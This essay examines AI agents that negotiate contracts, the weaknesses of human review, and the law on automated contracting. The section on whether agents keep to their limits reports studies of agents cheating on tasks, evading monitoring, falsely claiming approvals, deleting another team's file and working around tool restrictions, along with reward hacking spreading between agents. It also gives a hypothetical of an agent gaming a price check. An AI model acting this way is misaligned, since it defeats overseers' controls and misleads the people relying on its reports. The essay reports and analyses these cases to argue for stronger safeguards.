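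The hardest limits to write are those that software can't measure. Tomašev and colleagues say that people should delegate only work whose outcome someone can verify precisely, and should break up larger tasks until each piece meets that test. Price, quantity and payment dates are easy to verify, but an instruction like "Don't damage our relationship with this supplier" fails the test, and breaking it into smaller instructions won't help much.

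### Do agents keep to their limits?

A limit can be an instruction to the agent, or a check in separate software that the agent can't alter. An instruction protects the company only if the model obeys it, and models sometimes don't. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 AI models to solve cybersecurity problems without cheating. Stricter written rules cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the models cheated more under the stricter rules.

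The safety company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while two versions of Google's Gemini 4 cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating here includes crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent assigned to free up storage met its target by deleting a large file that another team was still using, much as a purchasing agent might meet its price target by giving away exclusivity.

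Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found similar behaviour in real work. Of 8,600 sessions with programming agents, around 2% included severe cases of evading monitoring, and about another 2% included severe cases of misrepresenting success. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorization or falsely claimed that reviewing agents had approved it. A company should therefore never take an agent's word that a manager has approved a contract. The signing system needs to get the approval directly from the manager.

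These figures come from tests that put models in situations that encourage cheating, and none of them measures how often negotiating agents break a price limit. But at a rate of 2%, a company that runs 2,000 negotiations a year would have 40 violations, and one could be in its largest contract, so instructions alone are not enough to enforce limits.

Software checks are much stronger if the agent has no other way to act. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions, including limits built into one of its own tools. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which removed the opportunity altogether. The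 equivalent in purchasing is to route every order through the system that checks the limits. If the agent can also buy from a supplier's website with a company credit card, a spending ceiling in the contract software won't limit those purchases.

An agent can also satisfy a check while defeating its purpose. Suppose the supplier wants $10.60 and the software rejects any unit price above $10.40. The agent could agree to $10.40 plus a one-time tooling charge of $40,000, which comes to $10.60 for each of the 200,000 brackets in the first year. The software would approve the deal unless someone had programmed it to check the total cost. Human buyers do this too, but they usually know when their boss would object, and they risk their jobs.

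*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that this behaviour can appear without prompting and then spread. When agents learned that the system would accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% of them cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. If a company's agents learn from a shared log of past deals, and an auditor marks the tooling charge as a violation but leaves it in the log, other agents may copy it. The auditor needs to remove the example from what the agents read and change the check to include the total cost.

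Even with enforced limits, a company depends on people to answer escalations, approve plans and read logs. If a manager approves the supplier's $9.60 offer after reading only the price, the company is no better off than if its agent had no limit on exclusivity.

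## The case against relying on human review

Prior approval, escalation and audit all depend on a person noticing when something is wrong. Critics of human review accept that people find some mistakes, but object that companies and regulators trust a reviewer's signature before anyone has measured how many mistakes the reviewer misses.

### Government algorithms and private contracts

Much of this criticism comes from research on governments. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on algorithms that help officials make decisions, such as whether to hold a defendant before trial. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some stressed the official's freedom to overrule the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green uses "human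 oversight" to mean a person's judgment on a single decision as the algorithm makes it, so his criticism applies to prior approval, not to mandates.

Green first argues that people can't do what the policies expect. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, affects experts as well as beginners, and training reduces but doesn't eliminate it. London police believed a face-recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were right. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people the algorithm would have released. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, which is a concern for contract tools that explain each edit.

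Green's second argument is that the promise of a human check persuades governments to adopt algorithms they would not otherwise trust. He says that if an algorithm needs frequent correction, an agency should improve it or stop using it.

Green notes that much of his analysis also applies outside government. Contract managers are as prone to automation bias as police officers. Vendors of negotiating agents can also use a sales pitch that Green criticises, claiming both that the machine outperforms people and that a person will guard against its mistakes.

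Other parts of Green's argument don't apply to business contracts. A government algorithm's errors mostly harm people who never chose it, and Green wants the public or an elected body to approve each system. A company bears most of the losses from its own bad contracts, so it has a reason to find out whether its reviewers are any good. A contract is also easier to check than a defendant's risk score, because a reviewer can compare a clause with what the parties agreed but can't know whether the defendant will commit a crime. Green's evidence is therefore more worrying for judgments about the future, such as whether a supplier will deliver, than for mistakes in the text.

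### Procedures in place of measurements

Williams makes a similar argument about lawyers. He studied the rules, ethics opinions and training materials on the use of AI in New York's courts. Under this combined guidance, lawyers should understand what a tool can and cannot do, check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task warrant, and certify that they have reviewed what they file.

To verify "in proportion", a lawyer must know how often the tool gets that task wrong. A court can't tell how much protection the review gives unless it knows how often reviewers catch errors. Researchers have measured such rates in cockpits, control rooms and clinics for decades. Williams found no comparable body of evidence for legal AI, and the New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

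Williams argues that institutions use procedure to make up for a lack of settled evidence about how much review is enough. Law firms require people to verify the output but don't specify how much verification is enough. Lawyers try a tool on a few documents and then trust it. Bar associations recommend consulting specialists, who lack settled evidence too. Courts and employers require training. A lawyer who certifies a filing takes responsibility for it, but the certification doesn't show that the review would have caught a mistake.

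A purchasing department can record that human review took place without recording whether it caught any errors. If its log shows that a manager approved all 40 of the year's high-stakes agreements before signature, an auditor would report full compliance. But the log would look the same whether the manager had found every error or none.

Williams does find good evidence for one kind of legal software, which sorts documents by relevance in large lawsuits. Courts have accepted its use for over a decade. Because the set of documents is fixed, lawyers can read a sample and estimate what share of the relevant ones the software missed. He thinks this method fails for text that AI writes, because each document is unique and nothing in a brief shows which case the tool failed to cite.

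A contract falls somewhere between the two. A legal brief might omit any of thousands of past decisions, but a checklist of standard protections for a supply contract might have only 15 entries, so a company can measure how well its reviewers apply it. It could delete some of these protections from 100 old contracts and count how many deletions its reviewers notice. This test wouldn't measure how well they notice omissions that aren't on the checklist.

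### Withers v. City of Aberdeen

One of Williams's examples is a dispute over legal fees in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. According to the court's *Sanctions Order* of June 2026, lawyers on both sides filed briefs that cited cases AI had invented.

The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a firm whose policy required lawyers to verify the AI tool's output independently. Most of the professional courses she took in 2025 had covered AI. She filed the output unchecked anyway, from a tool that, the judge found, she knew was not designed for Mississippi law. Her opponent, who worked alone and had no policy, didn't check either. Two months after apologising to the judge, the opponent filed more invented citations in another court. The judge fined the two lawyers $3,500 and $2,500 and barred both from taking new cases in that court for two years. (Williams writes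 that the court sent the lawyer with the policy on a training course. It sent the other one, because she alone had used AI without any training.)

A local lawyer also signed each brief without checking it. A company that requires two approvals for large contracts gains nothing from the second if each approver assumes the other has read the document.

The case is good evidence that a policy requiring review doesn't ensure that people do it, but it isn't evidence that careful review fails, because nobody tried it before filing. The court discovered the invented cases when it looked for them and couldn't find them, so a human check did work, at least for an error that is easy to confirm.

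Contracts usually have no such outside reader. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because penalties make skipping the check worse for them than doing it. The lawyers in *Withers* skipped it despite years of publicity about such penalties. A purchasing manager has even less to fear, since a gap in a liability clause may go unnoticed until a bracket fails, and the manager may have changed jobs by then.

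### The verification-value paradox

Suppose the company makes sure that its reviewers check everything. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that lawyers who do this will often lose most of what AI saved them. The calculation, which Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes from the paper, is

net value = efficiency gain − cost of verification

In an example from Above the Law, an AI tool does legal research that would take a person ten hours and cites 25 cases. Confirming that each case exists and supports the argument could take eight hours, or about 19 minutes per case, so the tool would save at most two hours. Yuvaraj adds that verification matters more for more important work, so the saving should shrink where the stakes are highest.

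In a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis and extends it to drafting and document review. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in a Canadian legal magazine, points out that he has no measurements of lawyers' time and devotes one paragraph to lawyers who never go to court. It also objects that lawyers already check their juniors' work.

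That last objection is strong for contracts. Suppose a junior lawyer takes six hours to draft the bracket contract and a senior lawyer takes two to check it. If AI writes the draft in minutes and the senior lawyer now needs three hours, the company still saves five. The saving disappears only if the check takes eight hours, which is longer than writing the contract from scratch. A reader of Slaw replied that an invented court case takes unusually long to verify because the reviewer keeps searching for something that doesn't exist. But a reviewer can usually tell that a contract refers to the wrong schedule by reading the contract itself.

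The paradox is probably a bigger problem for small contracts than for large ones, the opposite of what Yuvaraj expects, because the cost of checking a contract depends more on its length and complexity than on its price. A $1,200 review costs more than a $750 saving on shopping carts, but it is only 0.06% of the price of a $2 million bracket contract. On the bracket contract, the company may also be using the agent to get a better price rather than to save time.

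### Who takes the blame

The human operator nearest to an automated system may be blamed for its failure even if they couldn't control it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the blame they absorb protects the system's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of a critical water level, and the reading the operators relied on misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, but kept the reactor running.

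On the last day of a quarter, a contract manager in a purchasing department might receive 30 contracts that an AI agent has negotiated, each with a one-page summary, and have ten minutes to review each one. One summary doesn't mention the contract's uncapped price adjustment. When steel prices rise and the company overpays by $300,000, the approval log contains the manager's name but not that of the executive who bought the agent and decided that ten minutes was enough. If the company disciplines the manager and changes nothing else, the next manager will make the same mistake.

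Some reviewers who miss an error could have caught it. The lawyers in *Withers*, for example, were free to look up every case they cited. Whether it is fair to blame a reviewer depends on whether they had the full contract, enough time to read it and the authority to refuse it.

### What could replace a reviewer

Critics of human review don't generally want AI systems to run unsupervised. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it in practice. A trustworthy algorithm could make rule-like decisions mostly alone. Where a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is not trustworthy, people should decide without it. A company that followed this advice and didn't trust its AI agent with a merger would have people negotiate the deal rather than approve terms the agent had negotiated.

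For contracts, the most direct way to get the missing evidence is to test tools and reviewers on old agreements. Williams wants software that lets organisations run standard tests on their own documents. The tests would have to be fairly large. If a reviewer finds all of 20 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Getting that upper limit below 1% would take about 300 planted errors with none missed. The main objection is that old contracts mostly resemble routine new ones, so the results are least informative about unusual agreements. An update to the AI model can also make the results out of date.

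A company could instead have a second AI system check the first. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested this on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with inserted errors. The best system scored 68.8% on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct. Williams reports that the system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. All the systems had the most trouble with citations that misrepresented what real cases said, which is also the error most likely to change a legal outcome.

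A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an agent leaves a dangerous gap in 10% of contracts, and a checker misses 20% of gaps in a test that uses errors researchers invented. The company might expect 2% of its contracts to go out with a gap. But if the two models were trained on similar text, the gaps the agent overlooks may be the hardest for the checker to catch. If the checker misses 60% of those, 6% of contracts will go out with a gap. The company would need to test the checker on the agent's own mistakes to find this out.

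Software that applies fixed rules avoids this problem. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes having a language model suggest legal conclusions and a rule-based verifier block any that fail its checks. The paper concedes that legal questions often have competing interpretations. Such a verifier could check whether a liability cap excludes the indemnity, but not whether a supplier has used "reasonable efforts" to deliver on time.

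A company can also accept that some errors will get through and limit the damage. With a staged commitment, the manufacturer would order three months of brackets for $500,000 before committing to the rest of the year. But the supplier may charge more for the smaller order, and three uneventful months wouldn't reveal a gap in the indemnity. With an exit right, the manufacturer could leave the contract on 60 days' notice. This would limit the cost of a bad price if someone noticed it, but wouldn't recover $6 million after an accident. The supplier might also demand the same right and use it when brackets are scarce.

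Finally, the AI vendor could pay for the system's errors. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) treats AI falsehoods as a foreseeable engineering risk, not as random glitches, which strengthens the case for making the vendor liable for them. But customers can foresee the same risk, and a vendor cannot know what a customer forgot to tell its agent. A vendor that had to cover multimillion-dollar losses would raise its prices or refuse high-stakes work, and a fully protected customer would have less reason to check the system's work.

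### Is weak review better than none?

Supporters of human review can reply that it doesn't have to be good to be worthwhile. For the agent that leaves a liability gap in one contract in ten, a $1,200 review pays for itself even if the reviewer catches only 20% of the gaps, so a company can be better off with a reviewer who misses most of them than with no reviewer.

This holds only if the company would give its agent the same contracts with or without reviewers, and Green's second argument is that it might not. Suppose a company without reviewers lets its agent handle 100 contracts worth $50,000 each, and one contains an error that costs 10% of its value, or $5,000. With reviewers, the company feels safe enough to let the agent handle contracts worth $500,000 each. An error now costs $50,000, and if the reviewers catch half of all errors, the average loss is $25,000, five times what it was.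 The larger contracts may bring in enough to justify this loss, but a company that overestimates its reviewers will underestimate the loss.

Others defend approval because it makes someone accountable, whether or not that person catches errors. A low detection rate doesn't refute this, but Elish's argument is a serious problem for it, because recording who approved a contract provides little accountability if that person had no real control. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, warns that legal guarantees of human oversight may remain "largely formal" when users can't meaningfully scrutinise what AI produces. The accountability argument is much more convincing when applied to the executive who chooses the agent, sets its mandate and decides how many contracts each reviewer must read in a day. An executive who had to answer for the losses would also have good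 reason to find out what the reviewers miss.

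## What the law requires and who bears the loss

In most business deals, a contract can bind a company even if no person decided to make it. The law requires a human decision only in certain cases, such as US government contracts, mergers and some legal work. In other cases, a company may let its AI agent sign, but the company usually bears the loss if the agent signs a bad contract.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

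The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model text for the states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. The West Virginia Code's *Automated transaction* provision, which copies Section 14 of the model text, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, such as a supplier's sales manager, who clicks "accept" and has reason to know that this will complete the deal.

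Snell objected that when AI handles a contract from start to finish, no human has agreed to anything. Under the official comment to the 1999 act, however, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. In the comment's example, a carmaker's computer orders parts when stock data fall within set parameters, and the company's name on the order counts as its signature. This matters for the steel brackets because American law generally requires a signed record for sales of goods worth $500 or more.

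A language model fits this explanation less well than a stock-ordering program does. The drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming, although they foresaw autonomous systems and expected courts to adapt the definition. *Agentic commerce*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. On this view, a company that told its agent to "get us a good deal on brackets" might not have agreed to the result. But courts usually judge agreement by what the other side could reasonably conclude. A supplier who receives a firm acceptance from a manufacturer's purchasing system can't see whether the instructions behind it were vague, so a court would probably enforce the contract.

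Congress passed a similar rule in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, which also covers interstate deals in New York. Under the U.S. Code (2004), nobody can defeat a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." The act does not define when an action is attributable, so that depends on other law.

In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws for countries to enact, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide for legislators. Under Article 5, a contract can't be challenged solely because no person reviewed it, and the definitions include systems whose output isn't predetermined. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. An overview of enactments from UNCITRAL (2026), dated 1 September, has no column for this model law,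 so it records no enactments of it. Some may follow, since Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a project to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws.

### When an agent exceeds its mandate

Suppose the manufacturer's agent accepts $10.60 a bracket when its mandate caps the price at $10.40, and the supplier never saw the mandate. If a human buyer had done this, the company would normally have to honour the deal, because it had put the buyer in a position where a supplier would reasonably assume the buyer had the power to agree. The result is much the same under the 1999 act, which treats the software as the company's tool.

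Under Article 7 of the UNCITRAL model law, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action an automated system's action was. If they haven't, the action belongs to the person who used the system to take it, even if the outcome was unexpected. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A manufacturer that hires Pactum to negotiate therefore remains the buyer, although it may have a separate claim against Pactum.

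Attribution settles whose act it was but leaves open whether the company can escape the consequences. The model law's optional Article 8 offers an escape under two conditions. The company could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other side knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. Three cases show how hard it is to meet both conditions:

| What the agent accepts | Could the manufacturer reasonably have expected it? | Should the supplier have known it was unexpected? | Likely result |
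|---|---|---|---|
| $10.60 a bracket | Yes, the overshoot is small | No | The deal stands |
| $106.00 a bracket, from a misplaced decimal point | No | Yes | The supplier can't rely on it |
| Three years of exclusivity for a lower price | Probably, since the mandate did not forbid it | No, such clauses are common | The deal stands |

Article 8 therefore helps with absurd errors but does little about bad bargains that look plausible. Evidence about the agent's reliability may also count against the company. UNCITRAL notes that information about how a system works can help determine what its user should have expected, so if a vendor warned a manufacturer that the agent sometimes exceeds price limits, the manufacturer will struggle to argue that the overshoot was unexpected.

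A company can protect itself better by telling suppliers, before talks begin, that nothing binds it until a named manager signs. Article 5 leaves such a requirement intact. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms for businesses that want to agree in advance on rules for automated contracting. The European Law Institute, which hosts the project, has not yet approved the draft.

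### What lawyers can't hand over

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers may not rely on an AI tool alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's personal judgment. Lawyers who manage others must also set clear policies on AI and make sure staff follow them. The opinion is advisory, and each state enforces its own rules.

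Opinion 512 does not require a lawyer to reread everything, though. As Williams notes, a lawyer can check less when earlier tests give a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. In the opinion's own example, a lawyer who has compared an AI tool's summaries with a small set of contracts, and found them accurate, need not read every contract in a larger set. This is sensible for summaries of near-identical leases, but a test on leases is weak evidence of how accurately the tool will summarize a merger agreement. Williams's broader criticism, that lawyers lack the evidence they need to decide how much checking is enough, applies here too.

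State bars have begun to apply these duties to lawyers' use of AI agents. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* holds that AI creates no new ethical duties but leaves lawyers fully responsible for the work. National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) identifies it as Formal Opinion 2026-01 and reports that it covers agentic tools. When the Oregon bar considered whether law firms may let autonomous agents deal with prospective clients, it answered "Yes, qualified," according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026).

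New York's court rules took effect in June 2026 and include a model rule on careful review that individual judges may adopt. The model rule covers court filings, so it doesn't apply to a supply contract that no one files. Lawyers' ethics rules apply only once a lawyer represents the company in the deal or supervises the legal work, so they don't stop a purchasing department from running an AI agent with no lawyer involved.

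### Contracts that only an official can sign

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchasing, only contracting officers may enter into and sign contracts on the government's behalf. Each officer may act only within the limits of their delegated authority and must make sure the contract meets all legal requirements before signing. An agency can use AI to compare bids or draft terms, but it can't let the AI close the deal as Walmart's agents do.

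This rule also reverses the usual allocation of risk. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), farmers insured a wheat crop after a local representative of a government insurer told them that all of it qualified. Regulations excluded most of the crop because the farmers had reseeded it. After a drought destroyed the wheat, the Supreme Court ruled for the insurer, holding that anyone who deals with the government must find out whether its representative has authority. A supplier that accepts a promise from a federal agency's chatbot would bear the same risk. An official with the right authority can sometimes ratify an unauthorised commitment, but the supplier can't count on it.

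### Mergers

Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be natural persons. It also requires the board to approve a merger agreement before shareholders vote on it. An AI agent could negotiate the price of a merger, but it couldn't approve the merger on the board's behalf.

*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) shows how carefully the board has to act. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, arranged to sell it for $55 a share. The directors approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute oral presentation and without reading the agreement. The stock had been trading at about $38, but the Delaware Supreme Court still found the directors grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves about the company's value. A board that approved a merger today from a one-page AI summary would invite the same criticism.

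However, the directors might not have to pay. Since 1986, Delaware has let companies adopt charter provisions that shield directors from damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and from experts chosen with reasonable care. The statute refers to people, so it is unclear whether a board could rely directly on an AI report. The board would have a much stronger defence if the finance chief had checked the report and presented it as their own.

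In a second case, *Sjunde AP-Fonden v. Activision Blizzard* (2024), a shareholder challenged the video-game company's $68.7 billion sale to Microsoft. Activision's board had approved a draft that lacked a disclosure letter and the surviving company's charter, and it had left a dispute over dividends to a committee. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that the law required a board to approve at least an essentially complete agreement.

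Deal lawyers complained that boards routinely approved drafts with gaps. Delaware amended its statute within months, effective 1 August 2024. Under the new section 147, a board may approve an agreement "in final form or in substantially final form." The legislature explained that all material terms should be in the document or otherwise known to the board. Under another new section, disclosure letters generally don't count as part of the merger agreement the board must approve.

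The amendment makes it easier to involve AI late in a deal. An agent could fill in notice addresses after the board votes, but if it changed the price or the conditions for walking away, the directors would need to vote again because they would no longer have approved the agreement in substantially final form.

These approval rules depend on the type of transaction, not its risk. Delaware has no comparable statutory rule for a supply contract, even one large enough to bankrupt the company. The board must oversee the business in general, but it can delegate the contract to managers, who can delegate the negotiation to an agent.

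### European rules on oversight

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override the output and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a general rule that a person must approve every output.

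The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary business contracting. It covers areas such as employment, education, credit scoring of individuals, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Separate rules cover AI in the safety components of regulated products. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent's legal classification depends on where it operates, what it does and whose rights it affects, not on how it works internally. The paper classifies an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk. An agent that checks invoices and triggers payments is high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness.

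Article 14 therefore does not cover the agent buying steel brackets, however large the contract. It might cover an agent the same company used to set the pay of self-employed couriers, because the employment category includes decisions about the terms of work.

The duty does not apply yet, even for high-risk uses. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A simpler duty already applies to many negotiating chatbots, whose providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious.

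Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, protects individuals from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

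A company that supplies brackets has no rights under Article 22 of the GDPR, but a self-employed designer might. A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a human signs it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An AI agent's recommendation could also count as an automated decision if a manager routinely accepts whatever the agent recommends.

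### Signing without reading

A person who signs a contract is normally bound by it whether or not they read it. If a manager approves a contract from a summary that leaves out a clause, the clause still binds the company. Lenders to General Motors lost their security for a $1.5 billion loan after people approved a mistaken filing without noticing the error.

Careless approval can leave a company worse off than no approval. If the agent had signed alone, the manufacturer could at least argue that the clause was unexpected and that the supplier knew it. That argument is much weaker once a manager has received the full text and accepted it. The company legally bears the loss, though it may then blame the manager, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

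Courts can correct some mistakes through a remedy called reformation. If the bracket contract leaves out the 5% cap on price increases that both sides agreed to, a court can rewrite the clause to include it, as long as the manufacturer has clear evidence of the agreement. An agent's log of the negotiation could provide that evidence, which is a strong reason to keep complete logs even if nobody reads them before signing.

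Reformation won't close the gap between the indemnity and the liability cap, because the parties never agreed to close it. It also won't undo the exclusivity clause that the agent accepted in exchange for a price of $9.60. That was a bad bargain, but the written contract records it accurately.

A contract is harder to escape when only one side was mistaken. American courts generally ask whether the mistake concerned a basic assumption and seriously affected the deal. They also ask whether the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or whether enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Even then, a party can't escape if it bore the risk of the mistake. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper mistakenly advertised a used Jaguar for $25,995, about $12,000 below the dealer's intended price. The California Supreme Court let the dealer cancel the sale, finding that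 its failure to catch the error in proofreading did not by itself make it bear the risk.

That ruling should help a company whose agent misplaces a decimal point. A company that lets its agent sign unfamiliar terms unread is in a weaker position, because a party that goes ahead knowing its information is limited usually bears the risk.

The 1999 act gives some protection to a person who makes an error when dealing with another party's software. If a sales manager types $9.60 instead of $10.60 and the buyer's agent offers no chance to correct it, the manager may be able to cancel by reporting the error promptly, returning anything received and taking no benefit from the deal. The act doesn't give this right to a company whose own agent makes the error, which must rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

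### Quoine v. B2C2

When software makes a deal, it can be hard to decide who "knew" about a mistake. Singapore's highest court faced this question in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set prices automatically.

On 19 April 2017, after an oversight by Quoine, part of the software for its cryptocurrency exchange stopped receiving outside market prices. Most of the orders on the exchange disappeared. The exchange's software then wrongly classified some customers who had traded with borrowed money as short of collateral and began selling their bitcoin to buy ether, another cryptocurrency.

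When B2C2's program found too few orders to calculate a price, it fell back on offering ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04. The customers' forced orders matched this offer, and B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate it would have received around 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its own terms made completed trades irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

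Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. No one at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer had known from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had known that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. He had chosen the price to protect B2C2 when market data ran short, not to take advantage of anyone. The majority held that Quoine had broken its contract.

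One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test suited B2C2's deterministic program, which did only what its programmer had written, but it fits a language model badly. Suppose a supplier means to offer 200,000 brackets at $9.80 each but offers them at $0.98. The manufacturer's agent writes in its log that the price is probably an error and accepts the offer within a second. The supplier would receive $1.76 million less than it intended.

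A court would have no obvious programmer whose knowledge it could examine. The AI company's engineers trained the model but had never heard of the brackets, and the buyer who wrote the mandate knew about the brackets but not the offer. If the court considered only what these people knew, the manufacturer could keep a windfall that its own agent had recognised as a mistake.

Even the majority's test would probably count against the manufacturer if the buyer had instructed the agent, in its mandate, to accept obvious pricing errors before suppliers noticed them. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a similar rule, under which a system's design and the circumstances of its use could show its user's state of mind. They left it out because national laws differ, and let judges decide which facts matter.

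Mance's test works better for negotiating agents, because a court considers how a reasonable person would have understood the offer and doesn't have to attribute a mental state to the software. The American test, whether the other side had "reason to know" of the mistake, is already close to this. A court could treat the agent's log as evidence of how obvious the mistake was. The drawback is uncertainty in fast markets, where traders need to know that a completed trade will stand. That concern is weaker for a supply contract, since the parties can usually cancel the order before the supplier makes the goods.

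### Promises made by chatbots

Recent rulings on language models mostly concern chatbots, not agents that negotiate supply contracts. In a case reported in January 2026, a chatbot gave a user false information about a university, then promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court in China held that an AI system cannot make a legal declaration of its own, and that the promise did not express the will of the company behind the chatbot.

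A Canadian tribunal had reached a different result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims made after the flight. The tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told customers and ordered it to compensate him for negligent misrepresentation.

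The two rulings are compatible. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to answer customers' travel questions, whereas the Chinese company had not deployed its chatbot to offer compensation. An agent that a manufacturer authorises to buy brackets resembles Air Canada's chatbot, and the case for holding the company to its purchases is even stronger. If the same agent promised to invest in the supplier's factory, the Hangzhou court's reasoning would be more relevant, because no sensible supplier would expect a bracket-buying system to have that power.

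### Insurance and claims against the vendor

A company can't assume that its insurer will cover an AI agent's mistakes. Ordinary general liability insurance covers injuries and damage to property, so it wouldn't pay for an inflated price or an unwanted exclusivity clause. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add optional exclusions for generative AI, using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for American insurers. A company can find out whether an exclusion applies by checking its own policy.

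One of Verisk's forms applies to product liability. This could matter for clause 11.1 of the bracket contract, which requires the supplier to carry $10 million of such insurance. If the supplier used generative AI to design a bracket that later failed, the insurer might refuse to pay, and the manufacturer would have to recover its losses from the supplier's own funds. Requiring insurance "without an exclusion for AI" would address this.

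The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which would exclude claims based on almost any use of AI. A board with this exclusion in its policy could lose its cover if shareholders sued over a merger that the directors had assessed with an AI tool. Other insurers see a market in covering AI failures. Armilla began to offer such cover in 2025, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London.

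The manufacturer might also sue the vendor of its agent. UNCITRAL's model law does not affect such claims, so the result depends mainly on their contract. If that contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees, the manufacturer will bear most of a multimillion-dollar loss itself. Companies should negotiate this limit before they give an agent the power to sign.

### Which position the law supports

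No general rule of contract law requires a person to approve a contract for it to bind, which supports those who would let AI agents act within limits set in advance. There are exceptions for government contracts, mergers and lawyers' professional judgment, but they aren't defined by how much a company could lose. Anyone who wants a person to approve every high-stakes agreement therefore has to argue for it as good management.

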